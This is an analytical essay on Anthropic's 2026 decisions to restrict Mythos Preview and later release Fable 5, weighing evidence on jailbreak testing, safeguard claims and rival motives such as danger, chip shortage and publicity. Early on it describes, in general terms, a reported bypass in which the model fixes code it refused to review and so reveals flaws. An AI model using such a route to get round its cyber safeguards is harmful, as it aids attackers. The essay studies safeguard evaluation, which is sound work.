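Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 hours of attacks before launch produced no universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at random, at an average rate of one every 333 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a slightly lower rate. Fable 5 was open to the whole world, and ten equally skilled people working eight hours a day would spend 333 hours in just over four days.

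Amazon's researchers found something narrower: Fable 5 would fix code it had refused to review. This could matter because, as Kahn explains, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws. Moussouris argued that the model was only doing what defenders need and that this was "not a guardrail bypass". But Anthropic described the technique as "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards". Its filters were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities even when the purpose might be defensive, so by Anthropic's own standard a safeguard failed, though perhaps not an important one.

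The evidence on Moussouris's independence is mixed. Anthropic picked her, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that it wasn't paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticizing. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That may explain why her review didn't persuade officials, but it doesn't affect whether the review was correct.

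Moussouris predicted in her Luta Security review that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris was apparently wrong that nobody could block the technique, at least in the form Amazon reported, though blocking it did have a downside, as she predicted.

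Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is hard to check because the company did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the models' answers. It said that several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could match Fable 5's exploit code. But Amazon and the government had seen the evidence and could have contradicted a false claim.

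If the comparison is accurate, the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, so they don't show what the technique could have done on harder ones. Fable 5 might have repaired a subtle flaw that GPT-5.5 would miss, and revealed the flaw by doing so. The right test would apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. The government had reason to worry if Fable 5 succeeded, but if it still failed, the safeguards were blocking access to the dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but didn't describe such a test.

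Anthropic attributed the most favourable verdict on the safeguards to CAISI. It wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this finding itself or described its tests. Anthropic probably didn't invent the finding, because the Commerce Department could easily have denied it. But outsiders can't tell whether "extraordinarily" was the testers' word, which attacks they tried, or which other models they were using for comparison.

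The verdict is also hard to reconcile with a US official's statement to Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. CAISI's testers could have admired the safeguards as a whole and still wanted this gap closed. A short public summary from CAISI would be better evidence than the adjective Anthropic used.

### Why weaker models are the best comparison

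Restricting a model does little to protect people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, such as from a cheap public model, however alarming the restricted model's abilities look. The danger that could justify a restriction is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the best alternative.

For Mythos Preview in April, that difference was probably modest in finding flaws and large in exploiting them. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the difference for Fable 5 in June was close to zero on the tasks in Amazon's report. So Anthropic could call Mythos exceptional and the jailbreak ordinary without contradicting itself.

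Anthropic's argument in June nevertheless resembled AISLE's in April, since both showed cheap models repeating a result that somebody else had found alarming. Anthropic's comparison was fairer in one respect, because Amazon's researchers had also given Fable 5 the flawed code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched for its flaws. But neither comparison shows how the weaker models would do on harder tasks.

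In response, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That claim is about the underlying model, while Anthropic's was about what got past the safeguards. The two claims conflict only if the jailbreak could release the underlying model's best abilities. Some officials seem to have thought it could. On the night of the order, one told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself.

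The idea of a separate class had fairly good support in the spring, at least for exploits. The security experts who signed the open letter against the controls disagreed, writing that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The curl result supports them on finding flaws, but ExploitBench contradicts them on exploits, since Mythos Preview succeeded with 21 flaws and its nearest rival with two.

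By late June the class was harder to defend. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI had released its model without any export controls. Both models were available only to selected users, so who had access does not easily explain the difference in treatment.

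CyberGym can't settle the matter because the best models already score near the maximum, so two models that differ a lot in skill could get almost the same score. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. CyberGym also doesn't require a full exploit. A result for the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitBench would be much more useful.

Days later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, according to a CNN report republished by Hiru News. That suggests Mythos was ahead for a few months before a rival caught up.

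Models that anyone can download take longer to catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, was about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. The institute warned that this gap doesn't predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview. If the same gap held, keeping Mythos Preview from the public would have given defenders about five months before attackers could run an equivalent without safeguards.

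### Grading a claim about a model outsiders can't use

A technical claim deserves a high grade if an outside body designed the test, ran it and published the failures along with the successes, as UK AISI did. It deserves a middling grade if the company ran somebody else's test and the designers checked the records, as happened with ExploitBench. When only the company reports the result, as with the comparison of eight models and CAISI's verdict, the grade should be low until more details appear. These questions help with cases in between:

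1. Did the model find a flaw, write an exploit, or carry out a whole attack?
2. What did the testers give it at the start, and which defences did they switch off?
3. Which version did they test, and how many times?
4. Did weaker models get the same task, instructions and budget?
5. How many false alarms were there, and who decided what counted as one?
6. Would anyone have heard about the result if it had been embarrassing?

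A company sometimes has a good reason to keep its evidence secret for a while, such as a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. It can still publish a hash of the evidence, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. In practice, nobody can alter the text without changing the code. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of several unreleased documents about Mythos Preview's findings. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had exactly that text in April. The hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious. But if Anthropic had published a hash of Amazon's report on 12 June, anyone could have confirmed that the report existed by that date once it became public.

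## Weighing safety against other motives in the Mythos Preview release

In April 2026 Mythos Preview was probably the best model in the world at writing exploits, so Anthropic had a believable reason to keep it from the public. But Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve it widely, and the restriction brought the company a lot of flattering attention. Listing these rival explanations first, then asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each, works better than the usual approach of picking one explanation and collecting evidence for it.

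### Explanations that could fail

An explanation is worth testing only if some possible record could refute it. "Anthropic cares about safety" is too broad to test, because it fits almost anything the company might have done. The explanations below are easier to refute, and all concern the 7 April decision not to make the model generally available.

| Explanation | What it means | What would refute it |
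|---|---|---|
| Danger alone was enough | Anthropic would have held the model back even with plenty of chips, but would have released a harmless model despite the shortage | A plan to release the model as soon as chips arrived, whatever the state of the safeguards |
| Shortage alone was enough | Anthropic would have held back even a harmless model, but would have released this one if it had had the chips | Records showing that it could have served the public |
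| Either was enough | Anthropic would have held the model back for danger or for lack of chips | Proof that one of the two reasons was too weak |
| Publicity or commercial advantage drove it | Anthropic would have released the model if holding it back had brought no such benefit | Internal forecasts in which the restriction cost more than it gained |

The definitions don't overlap, which matters for the arithmetic later. Without the word "alone", "danger" and "shortage" would both be true if either reason was enough, and evidence for one would not count against the other.

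### Four kinds of test

Political scientists use process tracing to reconstruct a decision from documents, interviews and dates. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence into four tests, based on how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation should pass. A murder suspect must have been in town that day, so being abroad clears him, but being in town doesn't show that he is guilty. In a smoking-gun test, finding the suspect holding the gun would be strong evidence against him, but not finding him with it means little because most murderers are never caught that way. A doubly decisive test, such as clear camera footage of the killer's face, can convict one suspect and clear the rest. A straw-in-the-wind test only slightly favors one explanation.

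Later writers restated the tests as probabilities. The figures here are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Effect of finding it | Effect of not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 against |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 in favour | 1.4 to 1 against |
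| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 to 1 in favour | 20 to 1 against |

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman argued in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017) that real evidence falls along a continuous scale, so the four names are only rough labels. The labels are still useful for spotting the common mistake of treating a passed hoop test as a smoking gun.

### Signs of a shortage

The best evidence for a shortage comes from Anthropic. In late March, Fortune reported that the company had left unpublished blog posts about the model in a public data store. In one draft, Anthropic said the model was very expensive to serve and had to become more efficient before general release. Anthropic wrote this before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage, but the draft was meant for the public, so it isn't a private admission.

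The draft is nearly conclusive evidence that cost was one obstacle. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had too few chips, because a company can charge more for an expensive model. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, and some ordinary customers would surely have paid that. The draft also doesn't show that Anthropic would have waited if efficiency had been its only concern.

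In the passage on general release that Willison quoted from the April announcement, Anthropic mentioned only the safeguards it still needed. It may have dropped the point about cost because that was embarrassing, or because the danger had come to seem more important.

Anthropic showed plenty of signs of strain that spring. It had struggled at times to keep its services online as demand surged, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The article *Release tension* describes limits on how much customers could use Claude, particularly at certain times of day. The shortage explanation depends on signs like these, since a company with smooth service and idle chips could hardly have been too short of chips to launch a model. But a company growing that fast would probably have had outages even if danger was its only reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

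Dario Amodei told Emily Chang in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold in a quarter. If computing needs rose in line with revenue, by the end of March they were about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

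Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing capacity "by any reasonable standard", and said that a company with enough demand could always get more, though it "might just take a month or two". His denial is about whether the company planned sensibly, so Anthropic could still have been short of capacity in early April, and his own figures make that likely.

The other evidence of a shortage is second-hand. The Financial Times reported that spring, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic was holding back a wider release until it could serve the model reliably. The report would be nearly conclusive if those people had taken part in the decision, but weak evidence if they were investors or customers repeating what they had heard. Outsiders can't tell which they were.

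Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 April that OpenAI had sent investors a note praising its own supply of chips. The note's claim that a lack of computing capacity may have affected the Mythos release came from Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the Stratechery newsletter. Many people took the note as evidence about Mythos, but OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic that wanted to impress investors, was repeating an outsider's inference.

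In a separate memo to staff, described by The Decoder, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing capacity a "strategic mistake". OpenAI had good reason to write both memos whether or not the shortage had anything to do with Mythos, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

On 29 April The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access to Mythos Preview. Officials objected on security grounds and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model, according to *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP summary in The Star. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks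 was among the officials who believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

Bloomberg also reported the opposition, citing an unnamed administration official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The two news organisations may have got the story from the same person. The officials may have learned about Anthropic's chips from the company or from reading Thompson.

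Anthropic at first declined to comment, but a spokesperson later told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). This is the most direct denial on record, but it responded to a report about extending access to 70 more organisations. Anthropic could have had enough chips for 120 organisations but far too few for the public. Nearly any company in its position would also have denied a shortage, so the denial is another piece of weak evidence.

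### Signs that danger mattered

In the leaked draft, Anthropic also wrote that the model was far ahead of any other in hacking ability and that such models could soon outpace defenders. It planned to give defenders a head start by letting them use the model first. The danger explanation therefore also passes a hoop test, because Anthropic was worried, or at least said it was, before critics mentioned chips. This makes it hard to believe the company invented the danger in April to cover up a shortage.

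In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, Anthropic wrote that its decision to restrict the model was "largely due to" its hacking abilities. The word "largely" leaves room for other reasons. Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic's safety policy did not forbid general release, so its managers could also take costs and chip supply into account. If the policy had forbidden release, the danger would have been a sufficient reason almost by definition, and the policy would have come close to a doubly decisive test. The footnote slightly weakened Anthropic's case, which is a reason to believe the footnote.

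The form of the restriction is better evidence. Anthropic limited its partners to using the model for cybersecurity work. A company that is only short of chips has to limit how much people use a model, but has no obvious reason to care what they use it for. Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to banks or drug companies for any purpose. A defender of the shortage explanation can answer that security work was the most impressive use of scarce chips.

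Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million of free use hardly counts as evidence against a capacity shortage, because that was little more than a day's revenue. The company was then earning about $30 billion a year, according to Nolan (2026) in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*.

OpenAI boasted of having more chips than Anthropic, yet it limited its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected users. That suggests a company can restrict such a model without being short of capacity, though OpenAI may have been copying a successful idea. OpenAI released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, but Anthropic could have done something similar with Mythos Preview only if it had safeguards it trusted. In a later post about expanding Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and knew of no other developer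 that had.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that, by delaying the release, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic with a list of nine decisions that he thought had cost the company money and made AI safer, so he had a motive to make the sacrifice sound large. If Anthropic's chips were all in use that spring, it gave up less revenue than "sacrificed" suggests, although it may still have lost customers who would have come for the better model.

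### Publicity and commercial advantage

Anthropic gained from the restriction. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working closely with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers can decide which AI company a large business buys from. Anthropic was also reportedly preparing to sell shares. According to The Next Web, by the end of April the company was considering raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, up from about $380 billion earlier in the month.

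Restricting a model also has less obvious benefits for the company. *Release tension* argues that restricting the most advanced systems shifts power back to the companies that make them. A short customer list also makes distillation harder, since fewer people can collect the model's answers.

An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) reports that industry experts wondered whether Anthropic's claims were a marketing ploy. It also quotes Sacks, one of the company's sharpest critics, telling people to "take this seriously". Sacks had a motive to dismiss the claims, so his remark is decent evidence that he thought the danger was real. It isn't evidence of why Anthropic restricted the model, because a company can also use a real danger for marketing.

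The publicity explanation has to pass a hoop test too, since it requires that Anthropic could foresee the benefit. It passes, because Amodei was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2 in 2019 and knew how much attention such a decision gets. But the explanation also requires that Anthropic would otherwise have released the model, and nobody has produced evidence for that. A smoking gun would be a marketing plan that proposed the restriction before the security tests were done.

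A chip shortage would make the publicity explanation somewhat more plausible, because a company that can't serve many customers anyway loses fewer sales by restricting a model to get attention. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity start-up Charlemagne Labs, explained the restriction to Nolan without citing publicity. He shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to serve the model at scale.

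| Evidence | Origin | Explanation it bears on | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was too expensive for general release | Anthropic's draft | Shortage | Smoking gun, a weak one | Passed |
| The model was far ahead in hacking | Anthropic's draft | Danger | Hoop | Passed |
| Outages, usage limits and unplanned growth | Customers, press, Amodei | Shortage | Hoop | Passed |
| Anthropic was waiting until it could serve the model reliably | Unnamed people in the Financial Times | Shortage | Straw in the wind | Slightly in favour |
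| OpenAI's note to investors | Ben Thompson | Shortage | Straw in the wind | Almost no weight |
| White House worry about capacity | Unnamed people in The Wall Street Journal | Shortage | Straw in the wind | Slightly in favour |
| "Compute is not a constraint" | Anthropic's spokesperson | Shortage | Straw in the wind | Slightly against |
| Partners could use the model only for security | Anthropic's terms | Danger | Straw in the wind, a strong one | In favour |
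| Anthropic could expect good publicity | Outside experts, the GPT-2 precedent | Publicity | Hoop | Passed |

No public evidence both confirms one explanation for the April decision to restrict Mythos Preview and rules out the others, and none of the explanations has failed a test that would eliminate it. Intelligent people therefore still disagree about the company's motives.

### A calculation with invented likelihoods

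The table below uses probabilities to weigh the evidence as a whole. Each percentage in the first four rows is a guess at how likely that row's evidence would be if the explanation at the top of the column were true. The third row combines the outages with all the press reports of a shortage, because the reports may come from the same source.

| Evidence | Danger alone | Shortage alone | Either | Publicity |
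|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft mentions both cost and hacking | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| The terms allow only security work | 80% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Outages and reports of a shortage | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Anthropic denies a shortage | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| All four multiplied | 7.2% | 5.7% | 30.2% | 4.8% |
| Final probability | 15% | 12% | 63% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the four explanations were equally likely initially. Each figure in it is one of the four products divided by their sum, 47.9%. The explanation that either reason alone was enough is well ahead, at 63%. Adding columns gives a 78% chance that the danger was sufficient (15% plus 63%) and a 75% chance that the shortage was.

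The most important guess is the 20% at the top left. It may be too low, because any company with a huge model might mention its cost even if danger alone was holding up the release. Raising it to 50% doubles the probability of "danger alone" to 31%, lowers "either" to 52%, and reduces the chance that the shortage was sufficient from 75% to 61%.

Counting the same evidence more than once distorts the result as much. If the outages, the Financial Times report and the White House's worry each got a separate row with the same percentages, the chance that the shortage was sufficient would rise to 91% without any new information. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A cynic who began 70% sure that publicity drove the decision, and split the remaining 30% equally among the other explanations, would end up 44% sure.

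A more serious problem is that the four explanations leave out a fifth. Perhaps neither danger nor shortage was enough alone, and Anthropic held the model back only because it faced both. Almost all the evidence would look the same if either alone had been enough. If the fifth explanation has the same likelihoods as "either" and all five start with equal probabilities, those two explanations each end up at 39%. The probability that danger was sufficient then drops from 78% to 48%.

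The evidence that Anthropic considered both danger and a shortage is much stronger than the evidence for how much each one mattered. Publicity probably did not drive the decision, but that conclusion rests partly on the lack of any internal documents, and outsiders would find none whether or not publicity drove it.

### Does this kind of comparison improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies have used a similar method for decades. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, called it the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks which evidence is inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst keeps the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer hoped this would stop people from settling on a favourite early and looking only for evidence that supports it.

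The method has done poorly in trials. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel gave 50 intelligence analysts an invented case and randomly assigned them to use the method or not (*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, 2019). They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced this bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis (*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, 2008).

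*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, found that analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups tended to give an explanation more total probability when it was split into several versions, so anyone who lists "shortage alone" and "either" separately risks doing the same.

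In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested Heuer's method against a step-by-step version of the calculation above, which multiplies likelihoods. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them cope with overlapping evidence.

Simple arithmetic afterwards did help. In the 2018 study, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged several analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. Readers who want to judge Anthropic's decision could therefore ask a few people with different views to fill in the table separately, then average the results. A table is still useful for showing exactly where two people disagree, even if filling it in doesn't improve their judgment.

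### Why a group may have no single reason

Anthropic may not have had a single "real" reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Several people probably took part in the decision, and they may have agreed on what to do while disagreeing about why.

Three executives might vote on whether to hold back a model. The first thinks it is too dangerous to release but sees no shortage of chips. The second thinks the danger is exaggerated but that the company lacks the chips to serve the model. The third thinks both worries are overblown. They vote two to one for the restriction. Yet two of the three think the danger isn't serious enough to justify it, and a different two think the same of the shortage. Whether the company cites the danger or the shortage, it gives a reason that most of its leaders reject.

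Each of the two executives who voted for the restriction had a reason that was enough on its own to decide their vote. For the company, each reason only contributed to the decision, because the vote would have gone the other way if either had been missing. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting method meeting a few reasonable conditions can always prevent a group's conclusions from clashing like this.

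Amodei's view presumably counted for more than anyone else's at Anthropic, but even one person's reasons can be hard to identify. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position in explaining their choice. Amodei could sincerely say that safeguards decided the matter and still underestimate how much easier the choice was with the company's chips already in use.

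### Would they have restricted it anyway?

American courts often judge decisions that had both a good reason and a bad one. In Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher. It cited his obscene gestures at pupils and his call to a radio station, but the First Amendment protected only the call. The Supreme Court held that the board could escape liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without the radio call.

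Courts can apply this test without knowing what anyone was thinking, and it suits decisions by groups. But used carelessly, it gives a strange answer when two reasons are each sufficient. If either the danger or the shortage alone would have kept Mythos Preview from the public, someone who asks only whether each reason made a difference will conclude that neither did. To tell the explanations apart, they also need to ask whether each reason would have been enough on its own.

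| Explanation | Restricted if the model had been harmless? | Restricted if chips had been plentiful? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger alone was enough | No | Yes |
| Shortage alone was enough | Yes | No |
| Either was enough | Yes | Yes |
| Only both together were enough | No | No |

Publicity needs a third question, which is whether Anthropic would have held the model back if nobody would ever have heard about it.

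The answers also depend on what "plentiful" means. Anthropic might have had enough chips to sell the model to a few thousand businesses at a high price, but not to include it in every subscription. Each reason may also have been enough for only part of the delay. The danger might have justified a month of early access for defenders, and the shortage might explain the rest. In that case, the answer to whether Anthropic would have restricted the model anyway may differ between April and May.

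Answering the question also cannot establish what people were thinking. If Anthropic's managers had decided to restrict the model because of the danger before anyone mentioned the chip supply, the shortage played no part in the decision, even if it would have been enough on its own to lead to a restriction. Only a record of the discussion could show whether this happened.

Outsiders can learn something about Anthropic's motives by looking at similar companies with more chips, such as OpenAI, or by watching what happens when one of the reasons goes away. The most useful document would be a release plan written between 24 February, when Anthropic first let its staff use the model widely, and 7 April. If the plan set conditions for general release, they could show whether Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards, cheaper computing or both.

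## Comparing the reason with what the company did next

Outsiders have not seen a release plan for Mythos Preview, but a stated reason for restricting a model can partly serve as one. It implies when the restriction should end, whom it should cover and what the company should do in the meantime. Anyone can later compare those predictions with what happened.

| Stated reason | The restriction should end when | It should mainly cover | Meanwhile the company should |
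|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Safeguards hold, or attackers can get the same help elsewhere | People who might misuse the model | Build safeguards and help defenders |
| Lack of chips | Chips arrive, or the model gets cheaper to run | Whoever uses the most and pays the least | Buy capacity, ration use or raise prices |
| Government order or request | The government withdraws it | The people the government named | Negotiate, then restore access quickly |
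| Law | The law or the product changes | One country or region | Sell the product elsewhere |

It is best to write the predictions down as soon as the company announces the restriction, because people misremember what they expected. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, if the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. Someone who first thinks about Anthropic's April reason in December will probably find that everything since April fits it.

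If nobody wrote down a prediction, the company's own announcement is a useful substitute, because it is dated and the company can't blame a critic for the wording. But many announcements are too vague to be proved wrong. In April Anthropic said it hoped to release models like Mythos Preview widely once it had strong enough safeguards. It gave no release date and no test for the safeguards, and it would judge for itself when they were ready. Anthropic could still have broken the condition in a few ways, such as by releasing the model without any new safeguards.

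### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote fairly coherent English by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It cited "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It also called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

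If OpenAI meant this, we would expect it to have studied misuse while it waited, released more if the results were reassuring, and reported back in August, and it did all three. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, a version with 774 million and a six-month report on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, it gave larger versions to outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found in a survey that people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause.

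Meanwhile, other people were building copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy was weaker than the original. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, having used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model.

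From late August, a determined spammer could already download a copy of the model OpenAI was withholding. If danger was the reason for the restriction, we would expect OpenAI to have ended it about then, unless the copies were clearly worse. OpenAI waited ten more weeks, which fits better with another aim it had stated in February, to get AI researchers to think about what they should publish.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues, explains that OpenAI's monitoring of public forums found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2. This is only weak evidence against misuse, because competent propagandists don't post about their work in public forums. If such monitoring would catch real misuse 40% of the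 time, it would find nothing 60% of the time when misuse was happening and 100% of the time when it wasn't. Finding nothing would then favour "no misuse" by only about 1.7 to 1.

The months after the full release are better evidence, because anyone could then use the model and no wave of fake text followed. GPT-2 was therefore probably not very dangerous by the end of 2019. But this kind of worry was reasonable. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its models, which by then produced far better text than GPT-2.

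GPT-2 is weak evidence against later warnings, including Anthropic's about Mythos Preview, though people often cite it to dismiss them. It is one case, and OpenAI had openly said it was unsure. OpenAI also had no test showing that GPT-2 could do serious harm, whereas the UK AI Security Institute watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. And OpenAI had reason to be careful about smaller dangers, because it was deciding whether to let people download GPT-2, which it could never have undone. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls or rents, and in June it switched two of them off within hours.

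We also can't learn much from GPT-2 about publicity as a motive. OpenAI never sold the model, so it wasn't protecting sales, but it got a lot of attention in February and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. When it launched GPT-3 in 2020, it offered the model only through its own paid service and listed paying for research among its reasons, along with preventing misuse. It had not mentioned a commercial motive for restricting GPT-2, either because it had none or because it did not yet have a product to sell.

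### What the release of Fable 5 says about April

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it restricted Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic recalled its April condition and said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Some people found the quick change odd. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic had gone, in under three months, from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to launching publicly.

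The safeguards were at least real. Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had no filters that blocked cybersecurity requests. With its filters on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, although nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests. Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on models of this class for 30 days, to help it spot new attacks. This probably cost Anthropic some business, because companies with strict privacy rules dislike having their data kept.

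None of this would help a company that was only short of chips. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and Opus 4.8 answered in those instead, which also takes computing time. But a company that had spent two months saying publicly that the model was dangerous could hardly have released it without filters, whatever its original motive for restricting it.

The best evidence is that Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the filters, for Glasswing partners. Dianne Na Penn, the Anthropic product head, told Axios there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. Both versions have the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a typical answer should need about as much computing from either. A shortage of chips therefore can't easily explain why only Mythos 5 stayed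 restricted. Danger can explain it, and so can an agreement with the government, which Anthropic was consulting about who should get Mythos 5.

Other facts fit a chip shortage better. The new price was 60% lower than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic had written in a leaked draft from March that the model needed to become more efficient before general release. The lower price suggests that it did, though Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller profit. Anthropic was also still limiting access for subscribers, the customers a company short of chips would limit first. Subscribers, who pay a flat fee, were to lose the model after two weeks unless they bought credits, while customers who paid by use got full access from the first day.

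| What Anthropic did | Safety reason | Capacity reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by early June | Fits | Fits |
| Added new filters before the public release | Fits | Neutral |
| Kept Mythos 5 restricted while releasing Fable 5 | Fits well | Fits badly |
| Required 30-day data retention | Fits | Neutral |
| Cut the price by 60% | Neutral | Fits, if running costs fell |
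| Planned to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions | Neutral | Fits well |

The two obstacles, unfinished safeguards and a shortage of chips, shrank at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the two reasons. If Anthropic had finished its safeguards in May and waited until July for chips, or had the chips in May and waited for safeguards, the delay would have been strong evidence of which reason mattered more.

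The rationing shows that Anthropic could sell a scarce model to the public by charging for each use, so a shortage in April did not have to mean a limited release. Suppose a reader thought it 75% likely that the shortage would have been enough by itself to keep Mythos Preview from the public. If it was enough, a June launch required the shortage to ease a good deal in two months, and might have had a 30% chance. If it was never enough, a launch soon after the safeguards were ready might have had a 60% chance. The launch was then twice as likely if the shortage was not enough, so the reader's 75% falls to 60%. These figures are guesses, and the price cut suggests that the 30% is too low.

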